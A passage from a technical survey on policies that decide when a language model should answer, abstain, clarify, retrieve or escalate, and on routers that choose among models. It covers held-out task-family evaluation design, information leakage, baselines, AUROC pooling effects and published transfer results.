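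The consistent gains from belief-augmented generation are the best evidence for leaving the choice to a prompted model. The method requires no training and works with closed models. It also lets the model fit its question to the disagreement it has found, whereas a threshold can only determine when to ask. Prompting also becomes more competitive as models get stronger. When Tang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to list all plausible answers in one call, it scored 68.5 on their corrected questions, about the same as CircleClar's 68.9. With Qwen3-4B, CircleClar had a large lead. Sun likewise expects some of the gaps between prompts and policies to narrow as models improve.

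Good evidence also supports training the model itself to choose, since the fine-tuned model in the shopping task came within 0.002 of the separate chooser's reward. In more open settings, the main difficulty is getting labels. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) creates labels without human annotators. Several language models answer the same question, and the entropy of their grouped answers indicates whether the question needs clarifying. Another model checks the question for missing information, and a further model settles disagreements. A single model then learns from these labels, so the deployed system needs only one call.

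The labels can still mark a question as ambiguous when a model just lacks the knowledge to answer it. If one of five models gives a different answer, the entropy is 0.50, above the paper's threshold of 0.45, but that model may simply be wrong about an obscure fact. The check for missing information is meant to catch such cases, but it depends on another model's judgement. Tang and colleagues also consider the deployed model's own knowledge decisive, and labels from several models can't reflect it.

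The arguments for a separate policy are that developers can control it and that small models fail to act on their own assessments. A developer can inspect a threshold, forbid a repeated failed booking or increase the penalty for searching without retraining the language model. Sun's retrieval experiment gives the most direct support for a separate policy. The prompted model and one version of the policy used the same language model and passages, but success on medium questions rose from 14% with prompting to 88% with the policy. That policy still relied on the language model for its signal. A developer can combine the two approaches by letting the model assess the situation and write the reply while a policy chooses the action.

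These experiments support separating the decision from the model more strongly than they support learning the decision from data. Sun's policies and CircleClar are fixed rules with at most a few tuned settings, and the trained chooser in the shopping task barely improved on a fine-tuned model.

### Actions tested together

| Experiment | Actions available |
|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, image and logic questions | Answer, retrieve, escalate, abstain |
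| Baan and colleagues; Tang and colleagues | Answer, clarify, abstain |
| Liu and colleagues | Retrieve, clarify, reason step by step |
| Sun, finding a person | Open a profile, clarify, try another profile |
| Sun, calendar; Khebour and Krishnaswamy; Yang and colleagues | Answer, clarify |
| Sun, retrieval | Stop, retrieve |

None of these experiments offers all five actions, because none includes both clarifying and escalating. Jiang and colleagues offer the most actions, but their retrieval action brings in no information from outside the model. Only Liu and colleagues let the system choose between searching and asking the user a question. Their benchmark labels each case with a single cause, so it has no label for a question that needs both a search and a clarification.

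## How to design a held-out test across task families

A developer who has trained a policy on trivia, reading comprehension and algebra may find that users also send it questions about contracts. To estimate how well the policy will handle a new kind of task, the developer can leave one whole kind out of training and test on it. Most published tests hold out less than that. *OpenHalDet* (Li and colleagues) splits each dataset into 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test questions, so every test question closely resembles some of the training questions. *VL-RouterBench* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does much the same with 30,540 image questions and 17 models to choose from.

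| Test | What is new to the policy | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | The questions | The policy works on more questions from the same datasets |
| Held-out dataset | The source and style of the questions | The policy works on a new source of a familiar kind of question |
| Held-out family | The kind of task | The policy works on at least one kind of task it has never seen |

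Whether a test set counts as a held-out dataset or a held-out task family depends on what remains in training. HotpotQA contains factual questions that draw on several documents. When Wei and colleagues tested on it, other factual questions remained in training, so it was a held-out dataset but not a held-out family. To hold out the family, the developer has to remove those other questions as well. *FlexRouter* reports results on unused questions from its training tasks separately from results on excluded tasks, so readers can see how much of the score depends on familiarity with the tasks.

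### Choosing the families

The developer should write down the families before seeing any results, because afterwards it would be easy to merge a dataset where the policy failed with one where it did well.

Existing collections offer a starting point. OpenHalDet sorts its 17 datasets into 13 scenarios. Six of these are forms of question answering, which a developer might merge into one family while keeping code generation, summarisation and tool use apart. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, group 20 datasets by the reason a model should hold back:

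- nobody knows the answer
- the question rests on a false premise
- the facts may have changed since training
- the answer is a matter of opinion
- the context lacks a necessary detail
- the user's intention is unclear

Models abstained on nearly all the unanswerable questions in one dataset and almost none in another, so a test on one or two task families does not reliably predict performance on the others.

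These scenarios suit a policy with five actions because they call for different remedies. A search may help with outdated facts, and a clarifying question may help with an unclear intention. But Kirichenko and colleagues count a clarifying question as a form of abstention, so their labels don't show which action has the lowest loss. The developer still has to run every action to fill in the loss matrix.

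Each action should also be the best choice on some questions in at least three families, so that training still includes such questions when the design below holds out two families at once. If only one family contains ambiguous questions, for example, holding it out removes every training question on which clarifying is the best choice, and the policy will never ask for clarification.

Datasets on different subjects can share an origin. For AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues made unanswerable questions from GSM8K, GPQA and MMLU by deleting the text before the final question, and from MediQ's medical questions by deleting the patient's details. A policy that learned to abstain on short questions would appear to transfer from mathematics to medicine, so these datasets belong in one family. A developer who combined AbstentionBench with OpenHalDet would also get material from GSM8K and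 SQuAD 2.0 twice.

Duplicates can be harder to spot when only part of the input repeats. RAGTruth, for example, pairs each of 2,514 source texts with responses from six language models. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained a probe to find unsupported claims in these responses. The probe reads a separate model's activations as that model processes the finished response, so it can check text regardless of who or what wrote it.

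One study tested its probe on an unfamiliar model's responses by leaving one of the six models out of training. The other five models' responses to the same prompts would have stayed in the training data, so another version separated the source texts too. AUROC changed by −0.003 on average, with an interval of −0.018 to +0.013 that reflects differences between the six models. The repeated prompts therefore did little harm here, but it took the extra version to show this. The study also checked the effect of training on fewer responses, since any held-out test shrinks the training set.

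### One round, step by step

1. Write down the families, the costs, the actions, the signals and the settings to compare.
2. Remove near-duplicates, and put datasets with a shared source into the same family.
3. Set one family aside.
4. Choose the settings on the remaining families. Hold out each of these in turn, fit everything on the others, and keep the settings with the lowest average loss on the families held out.
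5. With those settings, refit the probe, the scaling, the calibration, the thresholds and the policy on all the remaining families.
6. Freeze everything, run the policy once on the family from step 3, and record its loss on every question.
7. Return that family to the pool, set another aside, and repeat from step 4 until every family has had its turn.

Step 4 holds out task families instead of random questions because the settings that work best on familiar tasks may be wrong for new ones. The family-based folds described earlier are used for the same reason.

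With six families, this procedure needs 41 probes for each probe setting. Six probes trained on five families each produce the final scores. Another 15 trained on four families produce the out-of-fold scores for the outer rounds, and 20 trained on three produce those for the inner rounds. The developer can run the language model once and store the activations, and fitting a linear probe to them takes little time.

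The rounds produce six slightly different policies, so the result measures the training procedure rather than any one policy. The developer can train the policy it deploys on all six families, but then no family is left to test that policy on.

Freezing the policy before testing has to cover even details that seem minor. AUROC fell by between 0.02 and 0.16 when Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally ran a model at a different numerical precision from the one used to fit the probe. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026), a study of when to retrieve, selects its prompts and thresholds on development data and changes nothing once testing begins. *Handoff Curves* (2026), a study of switching models partway through a conversation, discloses that its protocol was fixed after the data had been examined, so its evaluation sample was not fully held out.

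Rathmayr and colleagues estimated how much such choices can inflate a result. They had scored about 944 configurations on their test data. When they picked the best of 84 combinations on a random half of the data and scored it on the other half, they found that the first half had overstated AUROC by only 0.002 and F1, which depends on the threshold, by 0.007. Both halves contained the same tasks, so the experiment can't measure how much choosing settings on a task family meant to be held out would inflate a result.

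### How information leaks from the test family

Leakage through a probe is the easiest kind to overlook, because developers often train the probe before they start work on the policy. Suppose the developer trains one probe on all six families and then holds out families only when fitting the policy. The probe's scores will be as good on each test family as on familiar data, whereas Ha and Vo's experiments showed that they can be much worse on a new task. The policy will appear to transfer even though the probe that supplies its main signal was trained on answers from the test families.

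Choosing thresholds or calibrating on the held-out family leaks information in the same way. If a developer tries several thresholds on that family and reports the best result, the policy has been tuned on the family's labels. Scaling the signals by the family's averages is legitimate if the deployed system could do the same, but the developer should report it as adaptation with unlabelled questions.

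The format of an answer can reveal which dataset a question came from. Answers in OpenHalDet include option letters, short phrases, program code and structured tool calls, which differ in length and token probability. A policy can use these differences to learn one action for code and another for multiple-choice questions, without learning anything about the individual question. This inflates results on a random split and can cause the policy to choose the wrong action on a new family with a familiar format. A developer can check for this by training a small classifier to predict the dataset from the signals alone. If the classifier is nearly always right, the policy may be relying on the same information.

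The language model may also have seen the test data. Kirichenko and colleagues note that the training portion of CoCoNot, one of their sources, was used to fine-tune the Tülu models. A developer who can't retrain the model can at least avoid using such a dataset as the held-out family, or report its results separately.

### What to compare the policy with

The simplest baseline is the best fixed action, which the developer has to choose on the training families, as Huang and colleagues do when they pick the strongest single model from training data. The next simplest is the best single signal with one threshold, also chosen on the training families. If a forty-signal policy can't beat token entropy with a threshold, the other signals aren't worth including. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), which covers 21 datasets and 33 models, shows why these comparisons are necessary. Several recent routers, including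 commercial ones, failed to beat a simple baseline reliably.

A policy that sees only the dataset's name is a stronger baseline than it sounds. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) cites these average scores for methods that choose among language models:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best single model for everything | 68.01 |
| Best learned router | 71.94 |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.10 |
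| Best model for each question, chosen in hindsight | 91.64 |

A lookup table with one model per dataset would have beaten every learned router, though choosing the models in hindsight slightly inflates its score. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) finds the same pattern with 14 models and 294 questions. Routing could improve on the best single model on 29 questions, which that model got wrong and another got right. A fixed table that assigned one model to each type of task got 21 of these right, and splitting each type by language added 2 more. That left only 6 for a router that judges each question separately.

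On a held-out family, this table has no entry, so it falls back on the best fixed action from training. A useful substitute is the fixed action that works best on the new family. No deployed policy could know that action in advance, but comparing against it shows whether the learned policy can tell questions apart. Suppose always answering was best in training but loses 0.40 on the new family, where always retrieving would lose 0.25. A policy that loses 0.28 does better than always answering by 0.12, but it may only have learned to retrieve more often, since always retrieving would have lost 0.03 less.

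The last comparison is with the best possible choice for each question. Huang and colleagues compute it by picking the cheapest model that answers correctly, or the cheapest model overall if none does. These choices scored 95.60%, compared with 78.01% for the strongest single model. For the five actions, the best choice is the action with the lowest loss in each row of the loss matrix.

This ideal includes lucky guesses that no policy could predict. If 17 models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 99% of questions. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* measures the role of chance by running everything twice without changes, and 5.37% of the results differed. It counts an answer as correct only if the model was right both times. Averaging each action's losses over several runs would serve the same purpose for a policy.

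### Loss, regret and the rate of each action

The main measure is the average loss at costs the developer fixed before the test. Because the cost of a clarifying question is partly a guess, it makes sense to report the loss at two or three plausible values. Regret measures how far the policy falls short of the ideal:

regret = average of (loss of the chosen action − lowest loss available on that question).

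If the best choice for each question would give a loss of 0.10 in the example above, the policy's regret is 0.18. The developer should report loss and regret for each family, because the average can be good even if the policy does harm on one family.

The rate of each action shows how the policy achieved its result. In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed value in between for expressing uncertainty. Llama-3.1-8B, for which the problems were hard, learned to express uncertainty up to 100% of the time when that value was 0.5 or more, while Qwen3-8B, which solved most of the problems, almost never expressed it.

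Accuracy on the answered questions did not reveal excessive caution. With a reward of 0.8 for uncertainty, Llama's accuracy on those questions rose from 45.8% to 56.6% on one test set, but an F1 score that also penalises excessive caution fell from 45.8 to 12.7. A separate policy can also collapse into overusing a few options. Lu and colleagues cite evidence that trained routers tend to favour a few models.

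*CascadeLedger* (2026), which audits systems that pass requests from one model to another, has a useful format for such results. One table gives the score, coverage, abstention rate, number of calls and failure rate for each policy and data split. It also gives an interval for the difference in score from a reference policy on the same requests. For a family test, the splits would be task families, and the table would need a column for each of the five actions.

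### How pooling inflates AUROC

A single AUROC over all held-out families will often be too high, for the same reason that flagging every data-to-text response scored well on RAGTruth. Suppose two families have 100 questions each, and the model gets 10 wrong in family A and 50 wrong in family B. A signal that marks every question in B as risky and every question in A as safe has an AUROC of about 0.74 over both families together, but only 0.5 within each family, because all the scores there are tied.

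Pooling gives 60 wrong answers and 140 right ones, which form 8,400 pairs. In 4,500 of them the wrong answer comes from B and the right one from A, so the signal ranks them correctly. It ranks 500 pairs the wrong way round, and the other 3,400 are ties. The pooled AUROC is

(4,500 + 0.5 × 3,400) / 8,400 = 0.74.

Rathmayr and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in their own results. They averaged their probe's score with that of a classifier trained to mark unsupported passages. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.924 on the pooled test responses. When they calculated AUROC separately for each of the six models that wrote the responses, the average was 0.896. The share of responses containing unsupported claims ranged from 9.3% to 55.8% across models, so recognising the weaker models' responses was enough to improve the pooled ranking. Averaging over the three tasks instead gave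 0.901. Each of these averages still mixes either tasks or models, so an average over every combination of model and task might be lower again.

Pooling can also lower AUROC, because each round of a family test uses a different probe, and a score of 0.7 from one probe may mean the same as 0.5 from another. Calculating AUROC within each family and then averaging avoids both problems. However, AUROC is undefined for a family with only right answers and unreliable for one with very few wrong answers.

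Response length, the other shortcut on RAGTruth, explains little of how Rathmayr and colleagues' probe ranks responses. When they compared only responses of similar length, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881.

### Whether the policy could have changed anything

Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, shows that a signal can be nearly perfect while the policy that uses it achieves nothing. The paper studies gates, which are rules that replace a model's answer when a confidence score is low. A gate changes accuracy by

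Δ = P(replaced, and wrong became right) − P(replaced, and right became wrong),

or recoveries minus harms. Let e be the share of replaced answers that were wrong, r the chance that replacing a wrong answer fixes it, h the chance that replacing a right answer spoils it, and c the cost of a replacement. Replacing answers is worthwhile only if

er − (1 − e)h > c.

If 80% of the answers being replaced are wrong (e = 0.8), and replacement corrects 25% of the wrong answers (r = 0.25) but spoils 10% of the right ones (h = 0.10), each replacement gains 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.18 on average. That gain justifies a penalty (c) of 0.05 per replacement, but not one of 0.25. AUROC doesn't determine r, h or c. Even a signal that flags every error gains nothing if all the replacements are also wrong.

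Sethi observed this with Qwen2.5-3B in MiniHouse, a simple text game in which an agent moves around a house and handles objects. At each step, a verifier gave the model three rewordings of the prompt and counted how often it made the same choice. If fewer than half agreed, the verifier replaced the choice with a new sample. Agreement over a whole game ranked successes above failures with an AUROC of 0.990 (95% interval 0.95 to 1.00 in the abstract, 0.96 to 1.00 in the results section). Yet the agent succeeded on the same 11 of 30 tasks with and without the verifier.

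Three repetitions gave the same result. Both versions succeeded in the same 33 of 90 games, and the verifier used 4.32 times as many model calls. Four of the 30 tasks were duplicates, so Sethi merged them and counted 26. No outcome changed in those 26 tasks, but the data are still consistent with a true effect of up to 10.9 percentage points.

The same signal might have been useful for abstaining. With a loss of 1 for a failure and 0.30 for abstaining, 19 failures in 30 tasks give an average loss of 0.63 per task. A policy that abstained on exactly those 19 would reduce the average to 0.19. But the agreement score isn't complete until the game ends, and a real agent might already have done damage by then.

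A controlled experiment compared seven policies on 60 GSM8K arithmetic problems and 60 MiniHouse tasks, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Without a gate, the model got 56 of the arithmetic problems right, so a gate that only repairs wrong answers could change at most four outcomes. A paired test ignores problems on which two policies get the same result. If the policies are equally good, each remaining difference is equally likely to favour either one, so the probability that n differences all favour the same policy is 2 × 0.5^n. That is 0.125 for four, 0.063 for five and 0.031 for six. Reaching the usual 5% level therefore takes at least six differences, so even a perfect gate could not have shown a significant improvement on the arithmetic problems.

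The gates also never acted on the arithmetic problems, so all three policies with a verifier kept the model's answer all 60 times. Five of the six alternatives to the plain model solved one more problem than it did, but this is weak evidence of improvement because it was the same problem each time, and the model's answer to it varied when Sethi repeated the identical request. In MiniHouse, the verifiers replaced between 1.3% and 4.3% of choices. The policies that used them recovered three tasks between them, and simple voting among samples recovered the same three.

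These are small experiments on artificial tasks, so they can't settle whether verifiers are useful, but they do support two checks that take almost no effort. Before the test, the developer can count the questions in each family on which another action has a lower loss than the baseline, because the policy can beat the baseline only on those. Afterwards, the developer can report how often the policy departed from the baseline. Sethi calculates that a test with 60 tasks would detect a true improvement of 5 percentage points only 7.9% of the time, and that detecting it 80% of the time would take 157 tasks.

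Ties in confidence need similar care, because agreement among a few samples can take only a few values. In one of Sethi's datasets, the 30 most confident answers out of 50 were all correct, but the cutoff fell inside a group of eight tied answers. Ordering that group differently gave an accuracy as low as 96.7%. A developer should average the accuracy over the possible orders instead of using the file's order.

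### What six families can establish

Suppose a developer tests a policy on six task families of 1,000 questions each and measures how much lower its average loss is than that of the best fixed action. The gains are +0.06, +0.05, +0.04, +0.03, −0.02 and −0.04, and they average +0.02. The uncertainty around that average depends on what the developer wants to claim.

If the claim is about more questions from these six families in equal numbers, the question is the right unit. With a standard deviation of 0.5 in the gain per question, the 95% interval is

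0.02 ± 1.96 × 0.5/√6,000, or about +0.007 to +0.033.

The policy probably is better on this mixture. The calculation treats all 6,000 questions as independent, so near-duplicates would make the true interval wider.

If the claim is about new families of a similar kind, the developer has six observations. Their standard deviation is 0.0405, and with so few of them the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.57. The interval is

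0.02 ± 2.57 × 0.0405/√6, or about −0.02 to +0.06.

The policy might therefore, on average, make no difference or do harm. The range for a single new family is wider, from about −0.09 to +0.13 if gains across families follow a bell curve.

Collecting more questions from the same families would barely narrow the interval for new families. The choice of questions gives each family's gain a standard error of only about 0.016, and most of the variation in gains comes from real differences between families. If the average and the spread stayed the same, the developer would need about 19 families for the interval to exclude zero.

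The average also depends on which families users bring. If half of all questions came from the family with a gain of −0.04 and a tenth from each of the others, the overall gain would be

0.5 × (−0.04) + 0.1 × 0.16 = −0.004,

and the fixed action would be slightly better.

The interval for new families is only approximate, because the six rounds aren't independent. Any two rounds share four of their five training families, and each family tested in one round helps train the policy in the other five, so one unusual family can affect all six results. The families also aren't a random sample, since developers tend to choose tasks that already have public datasets with clear answers.

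A developer can avoid the shared training data by fitting one policy on some families and testing it only on the others. The interval then describes that one policy. But an even split of six families leaves only three for testing, and the interval's multiplier for three results is 4.30. Holding out each of the six in turn makes better use of so few families, as long as the developer publishes all six gains along with the average.

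## What transfer tests of policies have found

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) ran an early test of whether a policy that has learned when to abstain still works on a dataset it wasn't trained on. They trained BERT, a language model, on SQuAD, where the answer to each question is a phrase in an accompanying passage. BERT correctly answered 81% of new SQuAD questions, but between 18% and 48% of the questions in each of five other datasets with the same format.

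The policy was a small model that they call a calibrator. It predicts whether BERT's answer is right from seven inputs: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest answer probabilities. In each experiment, the calibrator trained on 1,600 questions from SQuAD and 1,600 from a second dataset, then faced an equal mix of SQuAD and a third dataset. The table gives averages over all 20 choices of second and third dataset:

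| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's top probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Top probability, with BERT also trained on the second dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the second dataset | **56.1%** | **29.4%** |
| Perfect ranking of BERT's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The top probability does badly because the same value corresponds to different accuracy on different datasets. At a probability of 0.6, BERT was right on about 80% of SQuAD questions but only 45% of questions from the other datasets. The calibrator can correct for this if it can tell from its inputs which questions are unfamiliar. Passage length seems to help with this, since coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7% without it.

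When Kamath and colleagues trained the calibrator only on the second dataset and tested it only on the third, it did barely better than the top probability. It had mainly learned to assign lower confidence to BERT's answers on unfamiliar questions, and was little better at predicting which of those answers would be wrong. It was also poor at identifying questions that the passage doesn't answer. On a version of SQuAD that includes such questions, it scored 54.0%, compared with 48.9% for always giving the most common response.

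The second dataset helped most when it resembled the third. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web page snippets as passages, each helped when the other was the third dataset. No other dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

These coverage figures also depend on a cutoff chosen using the test answers, because nobody can know in advance which cutoff will give exactly 80% accuracy. Even with that advantage, the better calibrator reduces expected loss only slightly. With the earlier penalties of 1 for an error and 0.30 for abstaining, its expected loss at this cutoff is 0.244 per question, compared with 0.252 for the top probability. Later tests use large language models that answer from memory, and some of these tests fix the cutoff beforehand.

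### Selecting answers or retraining the model

Terven and colleagues compared two ways of getting Qwen3-14B to abstain on factual questions. The first leaves the model unchanged and uses either a filter on its calibrated P(True) or the learned selector described earlier to determine whether its answer is shown. The second retrains the model with reinforcement learning to write "IDK" when it should abstain.

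During reinforcement learning, the model writes eight responses to a question, and each is rewarded using the score with threshold t described earlier. Training makes a response more likely if it scored higher than the others in its group. The first two variants give each question a single threshold and compare responses in groups of four or eight. The third uses groups of eight and trains on each question at three thresholds. The fourth is the same, except that the reward always uses t = 0.75, whatever threshold the prompt states.

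Training used thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and the main tests used 0.65 and 0.85. Each trained method had three runs. In the next table, utility and coverage are averages over the runs and the two test thresholds, while selective risk is calculated from all the answers pooled together.

| Method | TriviaQA: utility | TriviaQA: coverage | TriviaQA: risk | NQ-Open: utility | NQ-Open: coverage | NQ-Open: risk |
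|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that states the threshold | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Retrained, groups of four | −0.009 | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.038 | 12.8% | 55.6% |
| Retrained, groups of eight | −0.001 | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.036 | 12.5% | 54.1% |
| Retrained, three thresholds | +0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Retrained, fixed penalty | −0.027 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.077 | 23.4% | 58.5% |
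| Filter, uncalibrated | −0.075 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.229 | 50.7% | 70.4% |
| Filter, calibrated | +0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | **+0.043** | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | – | **0** | 0% | – |

On TriviaQA the selector beat the calibrated filter by 0.018 (99% interval 0.010 to 0.026) and was ahead in all three runs. The selector had learned from 8,000 labelled answers, so Terven and colleagues also used those labels to fit a logistic regression on the original P(True) score. The regression's utility was 0.024, the same as the filter's, so the selector's gain came from what it learned about questions and answers.

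Retraining greatly improved on the prompt, but only one variant beat always abstaining on TriviaQA, and none matched the calibrated filter. The variants didn't differ reliably from one another. For example, making the reward follow the stated threshold raised average utility by 0.036 but lowered it in one of the three runs. Reinforcement learning used 504 questions and the selector used 2,000, so the comparison between them is uneven. Despite using fewer questions, a retraining run took about two hours, compared with less than 40 minutes for the selector.

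A weakness in the reward may help explain these results. Suppose all eight responses to a question are answers, and four are right. At a threshold of t = 0.65, the right ones get a reward of 0.35 and the wrong ones −0.65. At t = 0.85, they get 0.15 and −0.85. The gap is 1 in both cases, and training uses only differences within the group, so the model can't learn from this group that wrong answers are penalized more at the higher threshold. The threshold affects training only when a group contains both answers and abstentions.

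Changing the threshold in the prompt had little effect on the retrained models. When the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the third variant's coverage on TriviaQA fell by only 2 percentage points, while the selector's fell from about 41% to 21%. This supports the earlier argument that a separate policy is easier to control.

### Better ranking and a worse decision

On NQ-Open, the selector's AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.648 for the original P(True). It therefore ranked answers on the new dataset slightly better than P(True) had on TriviaQA, where the AUROC was 0.779. Yet the calibrated filter made a gain on TriviaQA and the selector made a loss on NQ-Open. The results for each threshold help to explain why:

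| Test | t | Filter: coverage | Filter: risk | Filter: utility | Selector: coverage | Selector: risk | Selector: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.65 | 40.2% | 23.0% | +0.048 | 41% | 16.2% | +0.077 |
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.1% | 0% | 0.000 | 20.9% | 11.3% | +0.008 |
| NQ-Open | 0.65 | 21.2% | 63.2% | −0.060 | 14.7% | 45.7% | −0.016 |
| NQ-Open | 0.85 | 0.2% | 100% | −0.002 | 4.3% | 33.8% | −0.008 |

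The selector's utility on NQ-Open at t = 0.65, which equals coverage × (1 − risk − t), is

0.147 × (1 − 0.457 − 0.65) = −0.016.

The selector showed only answers that it estimated had more than a 65% chance of being right, but just 54.3% of them were right. Its ranking had improved, but its calibration, fitted on TriviaQA, overestimated accuracy on harder questions. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, so it can't detect this error.

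A stricter cutoff would hardly have helped. The answers that the selector scored above 0.85 were right 66.2% of the time. If it had shown only those while the penalty stayed at t = 0.65, its utility would have been

0.043 × (1 − 0.338 − 0.65) = +0.0005,

which is practically the same as always abstaining and rests on about 21 answers per run. Recalibrating the selector on NQ-Open could therefore have prevented the loss but would have gained little. A policy that answers rarely depends on the top of the ranking, and even there a third of the answers were wrong.

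The table also shows that almost all of the selector's extra coverage on TriviaQA came at t = 0.85, where the filter answered two of 2,000 questions. At t = 0.65 the two methods answered about equally often, but the selector had lower risk.

### What the grading audit changed

All these figures rely on exact matching, which marks an answer wrong unless it appears in a list of accepted answers. Terven and colleagues audited 150 responses, 75 from each dataset. ChatGPT proposed the labels, and one person, who could see the accepted answers, reviewed them all. Of the 62 responses that exact matching marked wrong, 40 were right, 19 were wrong and 3 were unclear. The audit confirmed all 64 responses marked right and all 24 abstentions. The sample wasn't random, so these counts don't give the grading's overall error rate.

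With the corrected labels, the selector's lead over the filter on TriviaQA stayed at 0.018. On NQ-Open, its utility rose from −0.012 to −0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.015 to +0.006. The correction removed two-thirds of the loss even though the audit covered only a small share of the responses, so a full audit might show a small gain. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether the selector is better or worse than always abstaining on NQ-Open. Kamath and colleagues had a similar problem with labels. In one sample of confident responses marked wrong, 62% were acceptable alternative answers or slightly different spans of text.

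### Models trained to abstain

An earlier round of experiments by Terven and colleagues used Qwen3-14B and two models with 1.7 billion parameters. Some runs rewarded only right answers, which encourages guessing, and others also penalised errors. Penalising errors raised utility for all three models on both TriviaQA and NQ-Open, by between 0.13 and 0.45. Part of what the models learned on TriviaQA therefore carried over to NQ-Open, but all three still scored lower there than they would have by always abstaining.

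Zeng and colleagues tested transfer with a method that handles expressions of uncertainty separately from answers. The method compares right and wrong answers only with each other, and the reward for expressing uncertainty rises when more of the model's answers to a question are wrong. This avoids the collapse into constant uncertainty described earlier.

One experiment trained on one set of maths problems and tested on five others. Another trained on exam questions from MMLU-Redux2 and tested on questions from the same set and on GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. The paper reports precision (the share of given answers that are right) and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and the share of all questions answered correctly). The approximate figures below are calculated from these two scores. The last column uses the same penalties as before and counts uncertainty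 as abstaining.

| Model and test set | Training | Right | Wrong | Uncertain | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Olympiad Bench (maths) | Before | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.30 |
| | After | 66% | 23% | 11% | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 (maths) | Before | 46% | 54% | 0% | 0.54 |
| | After | 45% | 29% | 26% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA-Diamond (science) | Before | 57% | 43% | 0% | 0.43 |
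| | After | 48% | 23% | 29% | 0.32 |

Training reduced the loss in all three cases. On MATH500, Llama gave almost as many right answers as before and about half as many wrong ones. But always abstaining would give a loss of 0.30, and only Qwen on Olympiad Bench had a lower loss. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen's precision rose from 56.6% to 67.7%, but its F1 fell from 56.6% to 56.2% because it also withheld some right answers.

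### Choosing among models

Researchers have run more transfer tests on routers, whose choice among language models resembles the decision to escalate.

*LLMRouterBench* tests routers on familiar tasks, because it splits its questions at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing. The best router beat GPT-5, the strongest single model on average, by up to 4%, and could match its accuracy at 31.7% lower cost. Several others did worse than GPT-5. OpenRouter, a commercial service, scored 24.7% lower, even though GPT-5 was among the models it could choose. That comparison is rough, because OpenRouter uses its own pool of models and the benchmark scored requests 0 if they still failed after ten retries.

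Routers did especially badly on questions that few models could answer. On 410 questions, at most three of 20 small models were right. Picking a model at random would succeed on at most 15% of these questions, and two of the leading routers succeeded on 24.6% and 23.2%. Those two routers were choosing models for questions from familiar datasets, so transfer isn't the only difficulty.

Huang and colleagues trained routers on 11 datasets of image questions and tested them on three others: MMMU (university-level questions), MathVision (maths) and ChartQA (charts). RouterDC fine-tunes an encoder that reads the question and image, and its accuracy fell from 73.6% on the familiar datasets to 68.8% on the new ones. Accuracy fell from 72.1% to 69.4% for VLC, a similar router, and from 71.6% to 55.5% for a small neural network that used fixed features.

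The paper describes the trained routers as remaining competitive, but the table for this test includes no single model for comparison. Separate results on the same three datasets imply an accuracy of about 79% for the strongest model and 66% for the cheapest. RouterDC was about ten points less accurate than the strongest model and cost roughly a fifth as much. The small neural network was less accurate than always using the cheapest model and cost several times as much.

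The router that Wei and colleagues trained on partial feedback had a more favourable average, and the results for each dataset show where its lead came from:

| Method | MBPP (programming) | HellaSwag (sentence completion) | HotpotQA (factual questions) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model | 34.4% | 25.5% | 27.5% | 29.1% |
| Largest model | **68.6%** | **84.0%** | 40.9% | 64.5% |
| RouterDC | 39.1% | 69.6% | 25.0% | 44.6% |
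| GraphRouter | 64.3% | 70.9% | 22.2% | 52.5% |
| Wei and colleagues' router | 68.2% | 83.7% | **46.3%** | **66.1%** |

The router's advantage on HotpotQA probably came from its training. On Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, it scored 43.0% and the largest model scored 29.2%. Some other model in the pool must have been much better at factual questions, and the router seems to have continued preferring that model on HotpotQA. A handwritten rule that sent factual questions to that model might have done as well. The results on MBPP and HellaSwag are what one would expect if the router nearly always chose the largest model.

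### Why similar-looking questions can mislead a router

*Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) examined why routers fail on new datasets. Many routers turn a question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then choose the model that did best on the 100 training questions with the nearest embeddings. On RouterBench, a collection of seven datasets, 95.5% of those nearest questions came from the question's own dataset, so the router did little more than look up which model suits that dataset.

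When Torti and colleagues held out a dataset, the neighbours for its questions could only come from other datasets. On average, 78.4% of them came from a single dataset, usually one close in topic or prompt format. That dataset was rarely the one whose records best predicted which model to use.

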